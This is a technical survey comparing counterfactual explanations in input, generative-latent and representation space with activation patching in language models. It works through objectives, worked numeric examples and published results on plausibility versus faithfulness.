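# Counterfactual explanations in latent and representation space, and activation patching

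## Counterfactual explanations and activation patching: the basic ideas

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have made a machine-learning model give a different output. In activation patching, a researcher copies some of the numbers that a neural network computes on one input into its computation on another, and measures how the output changes. Counterfactual explanations took shape in debates about automated decisions on people, such as who gets a loan. Activation patching belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps that a person can follow. Both methods change something and compare outputs, but they differ in what they change and where the new value comes from.

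### Counterfactuals as a search problem

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the idea the mathematical form that later work builds on. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. They were writing about European data-protection law, and such statements were appealing partly because a lender could offer them without explaining how its model works.

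To find the statement, they turn the training of a model round. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs are right. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Let f be the model, x the original input and y′ the output one would like to see instead. The counterfactual is the input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

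The first term is large when the model's output on x′ is far from y′, and the second is the distance between x′ and x. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. In practice, one solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (Artelt, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) uses the same objective, but allows any loss function in place of the squared difference and puts the weight on the distance instead of the first term. The search can get stuck in different local minima depending on where it starts, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points. They treat the different answers as a benefit, since one decision can have several useful counterfactuals.

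The counterfactual depends heavily on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. They then asked what would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. For a student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48, the search returned a grade-point average of −1.6 when it used ordinary squared distance and restricted race to its two coded values. Grade-point averages span a few points and LSAT scores span tens, so even an absurd change in grade-point average added little to the distance.

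To remedy this, they divided each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies) and added up absolute values instead of squares. The same student then kept the 3.7 and needed an LSAT score of 32.4. Sums of absolute values tend to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the result easier to state in a sentence.

For the black students in their examples, the counterfactuals changed race as well as the exam score, which is good evidence that the network's output depended on race. But as they point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it includes only some of the things the output depends on.

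### Fact and foil

The y′ in the objective is what the philosopher Peter Lipton called the *foil*, the alternative that did not happen. He called the event that did happen the *fact*. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought these terms into the study of AI explanations. People who ask "why P?" usually want to know why P happened rather than some Q. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. This is a good explanation of why she didn't leave the door closed, but not of why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would also be a reason to do that.

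For a model, the fact is the output it gave and the foil is the output we compare it with. Miller's later *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) states that an answer must give a cause of the fact, and that this cause must have no counterpart in the history of the foil. Lipton added that the question only makes sense if the two histories are otherwise much alike. For example, "Why a crow rather than a magpie?" is a more natural question than "Why a crow rather than an emu?"

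Explaining a difference between two outcomes is, strictly, a separate task from finding a minimal change to an input, and *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) criticizes the common practice of conflating them. The two overlap in practice because every counterfactual search needs a foil, the alternative outcome that the changed input should produce. Some methods also look for pertinent positives (small sets of present features that are enough to keep the prediction) and pertinent negatives (absent features whose addition would change it).

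### Why a search over pixels goes wrong

The law-school network has three inputs, whereas a classifier for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. By shifting each of these inputs a little, an optimiser can change the classifier's label while the image still looks the same to a person. Researchers call this change to the image an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues describe the smallest such perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name".

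So the search has found a nearby input on which the model gives the foil, but people can't interpret the change. A bank customer can do something with "£15,000 more income", but a radiologist learns nothing from a faint speckle over an entire photograph. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, mention one interpretation of such cases, that the speckle consists of features that are meaningful to the network but not to people. If that is right, the pixel counterfactual may be quite faithful, in that it reflects what the model computes, and still have no plausibility, meaning resemblance to real examples of the foil class.

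Wachter and colleagues suggest informally that the perturbed images lie slightly outside the "space of real-images". This space is usually called the *data manifold*, the region where real inputs lie, which is tiny compared with the set of all possible pixel grids. A distance penalty keeps x′ near x but does not keep it on the manifold. They conclude that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as from a close one, and that more research is needed before counterfactuals can reliably explain decisions about images.

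### Two spaces that both go by the name "latent"

One response is to search over something more compact than pixels. There are two candidates, and the literature often calls both "latent."

The first candidate is the *latent space* of a generative model, which is separate from the classifier being explained. The generative model learns to produce realistic images (or other data) from a short list of numbers z, and latent space here means the space of possible z. A small change to z might alter the age of a face or the thickness of a pen stroke. One can search over z, decode each z into an image, and run the classifier on that image. The classifier receives only decoded images, so the result is always an input that a person can look at. Whether that input is realistic depends on the generative model.

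The second candidate is the *representation space*, the space of the *hidden activations* of the model being explained. A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and the hidden activations are the intermediate lists. In a language model, they form a grid, with one vector at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the column of vectors above a token, called its residual stream, as the model's running state for that token. Components called attention heads let each position read from earlier positions but not later ones. To search the representation space, one splits the network at a layer, so that f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) is the activation at that layer and g is the rest of the network. One then looks for an activation h′ near h(x) for which g(h′) gives the foil. This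 space has no built-in decoder to turn h′ back into an input, and the objective does not guarantee that any input would produce h′.

A reader has to check which of the two an author means. For example, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "latent activations" for the hidden activations of the language model itself.

A version of the manifold problem also arises in representation space. The *activation manifold* is the region that a layer's activations occupy across all natural inputs. An optimiser can produce activations outside this region as easily as it can produce inputs outside the data manifold. Cruder interventions, such as setting activations to zero, can do the same, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, singles out zeroing as especially likely to do so.

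### Activation patching in three runs

Activation patching also changes hidden activations, but it takes the new values from activations recorded while the model runs on another input. In an invented example, the two inputs are the sentence openings "The king from Paris said that", which a language model might well continue with "he", and "The queen from Paris said that", which it might continue with "she".

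1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the king sentence and saves its hidden activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it the queen sentence and records the output. ("Corrupted" is only a label here, as there is nothing wrong with the queen sentence.)
3. In the patched run, the researcher gives it the queen sentence again, but overwrites the activation at one chosen place with the value saved from the king sentence. The later layers then compute as usual.

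If the model now leans towards "he", the copied activation carried information about the difference between the two sentences, and the later layers use that information. The king sentence provides the *source run* and the queen sentence the *target run*. Copying clean values into a corrupted run is called *denoising*, and copying corrupted values into a clean run is called *noising*. The two test different claims. In a real example, Lincroft and colleagues copy the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model changes its completion from "Rome" to "Paris".

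Some results of the king and queen experiment can be predicted from the architecture alone. Copying the activation at "The" does nothing, because it cannot depend on later words and so is identical in both runs. Copying the first vector at "king" has the same effect as changing the word in the input, so the patched run becomes the clean run. Copying the last layer's vector at "that" also produces the clean output, because the next-word prediction is computed from that vector. The interesting results come from patching between these extremes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual practice of sweeping over layers, positions and components to find where the effect is.

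The choice of sentence pair determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can identify components that handle the two people, but not those that represent that the answer should be a country, because that is the same in both sentences. Likewise, king and queen are both royal and both from Paris, so the experiment can't detect what represents royalty or Paris. This applies Lipton's requirement of a shared history as an experimental control. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) built *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks that use such pairs, including one on gender agreement. In one pair, "The author near the senators" should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators" by "are". They copy only the part of an activation that lies along a single direction.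 One of the methods they compare for finding that direction is distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it by training.

Some researchers create the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of using a second sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word swaps on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, and found that noise produced peak effects two to five times higher. They suspect that noise pushes the model's internals off their normal distribution, though they call their evidence tentative, and they recommend swaps. Swaps may not avoid this problem entirely, because the patched run combines activations from two different sentences, and perhaps no single sentence would produce that combination.

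### Measuring the effect

Before a language model outputs probabilities it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The *logit difference* is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, here "he" minus "she". It is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. To put different experiments on one scale, Zhang and Nanda divide the change that the patch causes by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

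recovered effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it completely restored the clean behaviour. For example, if the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and +2.2 in the patched run, the recovered effect is (2.2 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 5.2 / 7, or about 0.74. Arora and colleagues use a measure equal to the numerator alone, which is 5.2 here.

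The ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the same formula to study how language models count letters. To avoid this instability, it keeps only prompt pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.5.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities because a model's components add to the logits, while probabilities exaggerate some of those additions and understate others. With the illustrative numbers, if "he" and "she" shared all the probability, "he" would have 98% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 90% in the patched run. The same formula would then give 0.91 using probabilities, instead of 0.74 using the logit difference.

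They also describe a weakness of the logit difference. It rises when "he" becomes more likely, but also when the patch only damages the information that led the model to predict "she". If a patch wiped out all information about gender and made the two words equally likely, the logit difference would be 0 and the recovered effect 3/7, or 0.43, even though the patch had carried over no information about kings. They advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

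The table sets activation patching beside the three kinds of counterfactual search.

| Approach | Where the change is made | Where the new value comes from | Is there a search for it? | What constrains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual in input space | The input itself, such as income or pixels | An optimiser | Yes | Distance from the original input, sometimes with limits on each feature |
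| Counterfactual in latent space | The coordinates of an added generative model | An optimiser; the generator then decodes the result into an input | Yes | Distance from the original, and the range of inputs that the generator can produce |
| Counterfactual in representation space | The hidden activations of the explained model | An optimiser | Yes | Distance from the original activation, plus any penalty that the method adds |
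| Activation patching | The hidden activations of the explained model | A recorded run on another input | No; the researcher picks the pair of inputs and tries different places | The value must have occurred in the source run |

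## The case for counterfactuals drawn from a generative model's latent space

Searching over the latent code z of a generator G and showing the decoded image G(z) is one way to avoid the speckle that a search over pixels produces. Researchers who favour this approach think an explanation should show something that could occur. In *xGEMs*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) want examples that the process behind the training data could plausibly have produced, because these show how a classifier behaves when nobody is attacking it.

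*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the benefit with a classifier of circles and squares. In its training data the circles are all twice as large as the squares, so the classifier may have learned to use size instead of shape. A heat map of the important pixels can't reveal this because it only highlights what is already in the image. A realistic counterfactual could reveal it by showing a larger square that the classifier now labels a circle.

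In decisions about people, realism also makes the advice more useful. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, look for *recourse*, a set of changes that would get a person a better outcome. The smallest change that gets a client a loan might be a jump in income that people in similar circumstances almost never manage. A search limited to realistic clients might recommend higher monthly payments instead. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, add the practical argument that other methods fail on complex problems or need too much computation.

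### Searching over the latent code

Most of this work uses one of three kinds of generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an input into z and a decoder that rebuilds the input from z. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. It usually has no encoder, so one has to search for the z that best reproduces a given image. A normalising flow is an invertible network, so each input has exactly one z.

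Both methods from Joshi and colleagues encode the original x and then adjust z by gradient steps until the classifier's label switches. xGEMs minimises

L(x, G(z)) + λ · ℓ(f(G(z)), y′)

where L is the distance between the original and the decoded image, and ℓ is the classifier's loss with respect to the foil y′. This is the objective of Wachter and colleagues with G(z) in place of x′.

The recourse method REVISE starts from the stricter problem of finding the closest input to x that the classifier f would approve, among all inputs whose probability density p(x′) exceeds some threshold. Since p is unknown, Joshi and colleagues replace the density constraint with a generator G trained on the classifier's training data. They then minimise ℓ(f(G(z)), 1) + λ · c(x, G(z)) over z, where 1 stands for approval and c is a distance.

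Dombrowski and colleagues drop the distance term. If f is the classifier's score for the foil class, their update is

z ← z + η∇f(G(z))

where η is the step size and the gradient is with respect to z. They repeat it until the classifier reaches a chosen confidence, 99% in their main image classification experiments. They prefer to measure closeness along the data manifold, because a slightly rotated digit is far from the original pixel by pixel and yet hardly different. When they ran REVISE on photographs of faces, its distance term kept the results closer to the originals but made them less convincing to a separately trained classifier.

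### Why the change stays on the generator's surface

Let J be the Jacobian of G at z, the matrix that records how much each input coordinate changes when each latent coordinate changes. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Jᵀ∇f, where ∇f is now the classifier's gradient with respect to the input. The update moves z by ηJᵀ∇f, so to first order the decoded input moves by

J(ηJᵀ∇f) = ηJJᵀ∇f

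A step in input space would be η∇f. The factor JJᵀ removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface G traces out, because J can only produce directions along that surface. If the speckle lies in a direction that leaves the surface, the search can't move in that direction.

For example, the generator G(z) = (cos z, sin z) has one latent coordinate, and its outputs form the unit circle. The starting point z = 0 decodes to (1, 0). If the classifier's gradient there is (1, 1) and the step size is 0.5, the input-space step lands well off the circle at (1.5, 0.5), which is 1.58 from the centre. For the latent step, J is (0, 1), so Jᵀ∇f is 1 and z becomes 0.5, which decodes to about (0.88, 0.48). The first-order formula gives (1, 0.5), slightly outside the circle, but the decoded point is exactly on it because all of G's outputs are.

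A normalising flow needs a further argument because its latent space has as many dimensions as the input, so J is square and invertible and doesn't completely rule out any direction. Dombrowski and colleagues assume that the data lie within a thin layer of thickness δ around a lower-dimensional manifold. They prove that if the flow has learned the data distribution well enough, the part of JJᵀ that points out of the layer shrinks to zero as δ does. This happens because the flow has to squeeze most of a normal distribution of fixed width into the layer, so even a sizeable step in z hardly moves the input across it. They prove a similar result for autoencoders and GANs, but must assume that the generator can reproduce all of the data.

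They checked this on points along a helix in three dimensions, where one can calculate the distance to the manifold exactly. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance was 2.34 for gradient steps in input space and 0.01 for steps in the flow's latent space. On handwritten digits, turning a four into a nine closed the gap at the top without changing the slant or stroke width. On chest X-rays, turning "healthy" into "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) mostly brightened the centre of the image, which made the heart look bigger.

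The results were less clean with GANs, where the z found for a photograph reproduced it only roughly and in one case garbled an arm. One should therefore compare the counterfactual with the image decoded from that z, not with the photograph, or some of the apparent explanation will be reconstruction error.

### Where latent steps can still leave the data

The derivation keeps the search on the generator's surface, but parts of that surface may contain no data. If the data in the circle example filled only the arc from z = −0.3 to z = 0.3, the step to z = 0.5 would stay on the circle but leave the data. Joshi and colleagues report a similar failure in their own results. For one credit client, REVISE proposed a most recent bill of about 2,060 and a maximum bill over the last six months of about 1,549, which contradict each other. They suggest that searching over the inputs directly could avoid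 this, with explicit constraints and a penalty for leaving the manifold, somewhat like the autoencoder penalty in the contrastive explanations method.

*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (Pegios, Feragen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem on a curved sheet of points with a hole in the middle. Plain gradient steps in the latent spaces of both a VAE and a flow went through the hole.

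Their remedy is to make distance in the latent space depend on where z is. Their decoder outputs a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for each feature, and they construct σ to be small near the codes of the training data and very large elsewhere. From the Jacobians of μ and σ they form the matrix

M(z) = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

which measures how much the decoder's output, including its uncertainty, changes when z moves a little. A matrix that assigns lengths to small steps in this way is a *Riemannian metric*. The search then follows M⁻¹∇ℓ instead of the plain gradient ∇ℓ of the classification loss, rescaled to a fixed step length. At the edge of the data σ rises steeply and M becomes large, so the inverse suppresses movement in that direction. The search can still cross a gap, but only at a high cost.

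The metric also corrects for the arbitrary way a generator lays out its latent space. For example, G(z) = (cos 2z, sin 2z) traces the same circle as before, but J is twice as long, so the plain update moves the point four times as far around it. Without the rescaling, dividing by JᵀJ, which is 4 here, brings the point back to (0.88, 0.48).

Pegios and colleagues tested the method on census records, with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They started from 7,859 people whom it had correctly classified as earning less. After 100 steps, successful counterfactuals from the plain search were on average 0.33 from the nearest training example, compared with 0.06 for the Riemannian search. The plain search flipped 99% of the predictions and the Riemannian search 96%. The Riemannian search is slower, and after 50 steps it had flipped only 70%, against 99% for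 the plain search. On a credit dataset, it reduced the distance much less (0.021 against 0.026 after 100 steps) and flipped 92% of the predictions, against 100% for the plain search. It also needs a decoder with reliable uncertainty estimates, and the VAEs in these experiments had only five latent dimensions.

For photographs, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, think that staying on the manifold is not enough. A powerful image generator can produce a natural picture of a cat that the classifier labels a dog, so adversarial examples exist on the manifold too. Zaher and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of distance. Pixel distance matches human perception poorly, and the features of an ordinary classifier (which Pegios and colleagues use in a second version of their metric) have the same weaknesses as the classifier.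 They instead measure distance in the hidden layers of a *robust* vision model, one that resists adversarial perturbations.

Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), optimises a whole path instead of a single point. A geodesic is, roughly, a shortest path under a given metric. PCG places codes z₀, …, z_T along a path and minimises

E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ/δt) · ‖hₖ(G(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(G(zᵢ))‖²

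Here hₖ is the k-th of the chosen layers in the robust model, wₖ corrects for the layer's size, and δt is 1/T. E is small when the decoded images change smoothly in all these layers. z₀ is the code of the original image, and z_T starts as the code of a real image of the foil class.

In the first phase, both ends of the path stay fixed while the optimiser moves the points between them. In the second phase, it also moves z_T and minimises E + λ · ℓ(f(G(z_T)), y′), gradually raising λ. At intervals, the method takes the point nearest to the original among those on the path that already have the foil label, and makes it the new end. This moves the end towards the original without losing the foil label.

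On a dataset of animal faces, PCG changed the label in 95% of cases, about as often as the older latent methods (92% to 98%). Zaher and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated and real images by the statistics of their features in an image-recognition network. PCG scored 8.3 against 12.7 for the best of the older methods (lower is better). When the features came from a robust network, the scores were 9.1 and 28.3. The robust scores favour PCG partly because it minimises change in robust features, so its smaller lead on the ordinary measure is better evidence. By one of the two pixel distances, REVISE stayed closer to the original than PCG did (0.73 against 1.14), as expected, since REVISE minimises pixel distance.

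Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, are a newer choice of generator. Pegios and colleagues cite four counterfactual methods that use them. Such methods typically add noise to the original image, then use the classifier's gradient to steer the noise removal. Pegios and colleagues leave extending their Riemannian approach to diffusion models for future work.

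*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) applies diffusion to a related task, showing what an image would have looked like if one of its causes had been different, with no classifier to explain. On handwritten digits, an earlier diffusion method called DiffSCM best preserved the identity of the original because it was poor at making the requested change. A counterfactual explanation can also get a good closeness score by changing too little, so one has to read closeness together with the share of labels that flipped.

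### Whether the realism comes from the classifier or the generator

Dombrowski and colleagues also tested their counterfactuals on simple classifiers that had not been used to make them. These classifiers assigned the latent-space counterfactuals to the foil class much more often than they did adversarial examples. This is good evidence that the images are realistic. But if all classifiers classify a counterfactual image as a nine, it is less clear what we learn from it about the classifier we wanted to explain.

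Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) make the main objection to latent search in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. The generator has learned from the data what a seven looks like, so it may draw a convincing seven even for a classifier that has learned something quite different. They used three methods to turn a handwritten nine into a seven for a simple classifier. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the nine, a method that minimises the classifier's uncertainty returned something like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a plausible seven. The classifier gave all three images a high probability of being a seven, so its output can't show which one best reflects what it has learned.

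They therefore distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have been drawn from p(x | y′), the real distribution of the foil class. It is faithful if it could have been drawn from p_θ(x | y′), the distribution that the classifier, with weights θ, has learned for that class. This sense of faithfulness is narrower than the usual one because it concerns what the classifier has learned about the data, not the steps by which it computes an answer.

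The learned distribution is estimated by sampling, with the negative of the foil's logit as the energy. Each sample starts as a random input and repeatedly moves towards lower energy, with a little noise added at each step. *Unfaithfulness* is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples, and *implausibility* is its average distance to real examples of the foil class.

Their own method, ECCCo, does without a generator. It searches over the input x′ and minimises

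ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) + λ₂ · E(x′ | y′) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

where d is the distance to the original, E is the energy and Ω is a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty comes from conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data to work out which labels one can't reasonably exclude for a given input. Ω grows with the number of such labels. A variant, ECCCo+, searches over only the directions in which the data vary most.

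The table gives their results on a dataset of California house prices. Lower values are better throughout. The two classifiers are an ensemble of ordinary neural networks and an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to generate the data as well as classify it.

| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
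|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary networks, plausibility and faithfulness conflict. REVISE gives the most plausible counterfactuals, while ECCCo gives the most faithful but least plausible ones. Altmeyer and colleagues think ECCCo's low plausibility accurately reflects what these networks have learned. For the joint energy models, the conflict mostly disappears, and REVISE is as faithful as ECCCo.

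The gap on ordinary networks is easy to overinterpret, because ECCCo minimises the same energy that defines the faithfulness measure and so should score best on it. REVISE also scores slightly better than the search of Wachter and colleagues, which has no generator to interfere. On handwritten digits with a simple network, the unfaithfulness scores were very close, at 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.247 for Wachter and colleagues and 0.248 for REVISE. The objection is sound in principle, but these experiments don't show that latent search does much harm.

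The more outside models a method relies on for realism, the harder it is to say which features of the picture are due to the classifier. This problem affects PCG more than REVISE, because PCG measures distance with a robust model that is neither the classifier nor the generator.

### The reply open to the latent-space school

One reply is to hold the generator fixed and compare classifiers. If two classifiers share a generator and a starting image but get different counterfactuals, the difference must come from the classifiers or from chance in the search. Joshi and colleagues ran such a comparison with xGEMs on photographs of celebrities. They trained one hair-colour classifier on all faces with black or blond hair, and another on a biased selection in which all the black-haired people were male and all the blond people were female. They used a separate gender classifier to count how often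 the counterfactual for hair colour also changed the person's apparent gender.

This happened for 17% of the images with the first classifier and 43% with the biased one. For blond women the share rose from 5% to 50%. For black-haired women it fell from 1.6% to 0.5%, as expected, because changing a woman's gender would not raise the blond score of a classifier that associates blond hair with women. A generator that drew plausible faces without using the classifier could not produce this pattern.

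The 17% is harder to interpret. The first classifier may rely on gender a little, or the generator may have learned that hair colour and gender go together in these photographs and changed both at once. The comparison supports a claim about the difference between the two classifiers, but not about how much either relies on gender.

The reply also doesn't help with features the generator can't draw. Altmeyer and colleagues found ECCCo+ less faithful than ECCCo for the simple digit network, and they suspect the network was sensitive to variation the reduced space left out. A VAE that blurs fine texture would likewise hide a classifier's reliance on texture. A better generator partly addresses this for someone who wants to know how a classifier treats realistic inputs, but someone looking for weaknesses an attacker could exploit also has to search outside the generator's range.

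## The case for counterfactuals built in the explained model's own representations

Instead of searching with a generator, a method can edit the explained model's hidden activations. The model computes its output directly from the edited activations, so the explanation doesn't depend on a second model. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) make this argument for their method in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. An earlier method trained a separate network to produce explanations, which leaves it unclear whether the explanations match what the classifier does. They call their method "faithful by design" because it works on the classifier's own features.

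Working in the model's own representations also has practical advantages. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, point out that generator-based methods can be limited to small problems because realistic images are hard to produce, though this argument has weakened as image generators have improved. Text poses a different difficulty because words are discrete, with no intermediate values for a gradient step to reach. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, note that counterfactual methods for images rely on continuous inputs, which language lacks. A language model's hidden activations are continuous, so one can adjust them in small steps.

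An unrestricted search over activations would bring back the speckle problem, and people can't inspect an activation vector by eye as they can a picture. Researchers therefore limit the search to changes that people can interpret, such as pieces of another image or directions that represent a concept.

### Swapping regions between two images

Goyal and colleagues split an image classifier into a feature extractor f and a decision part g. The extractor turns an image into a grid of vectors, each describing one region of the image. In their bird classifier, the grid is 7 by 7 and each vector has 512 numbers. The decision part turns the grid into a log-probability for each class.

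The image to explain is the *query* I, which the classifier assigns to class c. They choose a second image, the *distractor* I′, which the classifier assigns to the foil class c′. They then replace some of the query's cells with cells from the distractor:

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

The list a has one entry per cell, 1 to replace the cell and 0 to keep it, and ∘ multiplies each cell by its entry. The permutation matrix P rearranges the distractor's cells, so a cell from the top left of one bird can land anywhere on the other. Replacing every cell would turn the query into the distractor, so they look for the smallest number of replacements that makes c′ the most probable class. They call this the *minimum-edit counterfactual problem*.

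There are too many combinations to check them all, so the simpler of the two methods uses a greedy search. It tries every pairing of a query cell with a distractor cell (49 × 49, or 2,401 pairs for the birds), runs g on each result, and keeps the replacement that raises the probability of c′ the most. It repeats this until the label changes, which took an average of 5.3 replacements when the foil was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one.

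The other method uses gradient descent instead of trying every pair. The entries of *a* become fractions that sum to one, as do the entries in each row of *P*, and an extra penalty can push them back towards zeros and ones. On the bird images, it found the same solution as exhaustive search in 79.98% of cases, and on average it reached 92% of the distractor-class probability that exhaustive search did. It is therefore a reasonable substitute when the grid is too large to search exhaustively. Neither method guarantees the fewest replacements overall, because both choose them one at a time.

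This method is activation patching with a search added. Each replacement copies a hidden vector from the distractor's run (the source) into the query's run (the target). If P left every cell in place and one tried each position once, the result would be an ordinary patching sweep over the positions of one layer. Goyal and colleagues instead have an algorithm choose the mask a to try to flip the label, and they let a vector move to a new position.

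They also give up a control, because two bird photographs differ in pose, lighting and background as well as species, while the king and queen sentences differ in only one word. A copied cell can carry any of these differences. Goyal and colleagues partly checked for this by changing the distractor photograph. The search picked the same query cell first in 78% of cases when the new photograph showed the same foil species, and in 42% when it showed a different one. The chosen region therefore depends more on the foil species than on the particular photograph, as it should in an answer to "why this bird rather than that one?"

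### A head in place of a wing

The minimum-edit problem does not require the two regions to show the same part of the bird. Suppose g adds up one number per cell and predicts the foil when the total is positive. In the query, the wing contributes −3, the head −1 and the background +1, for a total of −3. In the distractor, the wing contributes 0, the head +2 and the background −1.

The best single replacement puts the distractor's head where the query's wing was. This raises the total by 5 to +2 and flips the label, but the result is a bird with two heads and no wing. Swapping wing for wing, or head for head, raises the total only to 0. A sensible counterfactual needs both of these swaps, so a search for the fewest edits returns the two-headed bird instead.

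One example from Goyal and colleagues replaces a bird's head with another bird's long legs. When Vandenhende and colleagues ran Goyal's method on the same collection of bird photographs, only 8.3% of the replacements swapped a body part for the same part of another bird.

Their remedy adds a term for semantic consistency. An auxiliary network u, trained on images without labels, gives each cell a vector of its own. The probability that query cell i shows the same part as distractor cell j is

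s(i, j) = exp(uᵢ · u′ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · u′ₖ / τ)

where τ controls how sharply the probability concentrates on the best match. At each step, the search picks the replacement with the highest value of log p(c′) + λ log s(i, j), where p(c′) is the classifier's probability for the foil after the replacement. They also let the search draw on several distractor images. To keep this affordable, they run the classifier on only the 10% of pairs that match best.

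Together, the consistency term and a larger choice of distractors raised the share of replacements that matched the same part from 8.3% to 35.3%, though about two-thirds still did not match. The average number of replacements fell from 5.5 to 3.9. This drop came from the larger choice of distractors, since the consistency term alone increased the number to 6.8, as expected, while raising the share of matches to 22.0%.

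The auxiliary network is a second model, which this approach was supposed to avoid. Vandenhende and colleagues tried matching with the bird classifier's own features instead, but these did much worse (10.1% against 22.0% with a single distractor). They attribute this to the classifier's training, which teaches it to tell different kinds of beak apart rather than group beaks together.

They maintain that their explanations are still faithful, because the auxiliary network only influences which replacement the search picks and the classifier itself computes the new prediction. This is correct, but it is also true of REVISE, and Altmeyer and colleagues' objection to REVISE applies here too, because an outside model still influences which label-flipping change people see. If the classifier does count a head in the wrong place as evidence, the consistency term will tend to hide it. The problem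 is milder than with a generator, though, because the auxiliary network only ranks vectors that the classifier has computed and can't create new ones.

Both groups also tested whether the highlighted regions help people learn to tell bird species apart. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, 26 graduate students scored 78.8% after training with the counterfactuals, 74.3% with heat maps and 71.1% with no explanation. The difference between counterfactuals and heat maps reached a confidence level of only 51%, so it is hardly evidence that counterfactuals teach better. Vandenhende and colleagues found scores of 80.5% for their method and 76.7% for the earlier one on randomly chosen image pairs. These scores measure how useful an explanation is to a learner, but a useful explanation could still be unfaithful to the model.

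These results are now mostly of historical interest. The bird classifiers were VGG-16 and ResNet-50, convolutional networks designed in 2014 and 2015, and the figures may not hold for current vision models. Most later work on editing representations has been on language models, where the edits usually follow directions in activation space.

### Keeping only what separates the fact from the foil

The simplest such direction comes from the model's own output layer. Many classifiers end with a linear step that multiplies the last hidden vector h by one weight vector per class to give the logits. Jacovi and colleagues subtract the foil's weight vector from the fact's:

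u = w_fact − w_foil

The gap between the two logits is then uᵀh. They keep only the part of h that lies along u, which is

C(h) = (uuᵀ / uᵀu) h

For example, if the weights are (2, 1) for the fact and (0, 1) for the foil, and h is (1.5, 3), the logits are 6 and 3. The difference u is (2, 0), so the projection keeps (1.5, 0). The logits become 3 and 0, and the gap of 3 survives. The second coordinate of h supported both classes equally, so it plays no part in why the model chose one over the other. (Jacovi and colleagues write that one can discard such directions without influencing the two logits, but strictly only their difference stays the same.)

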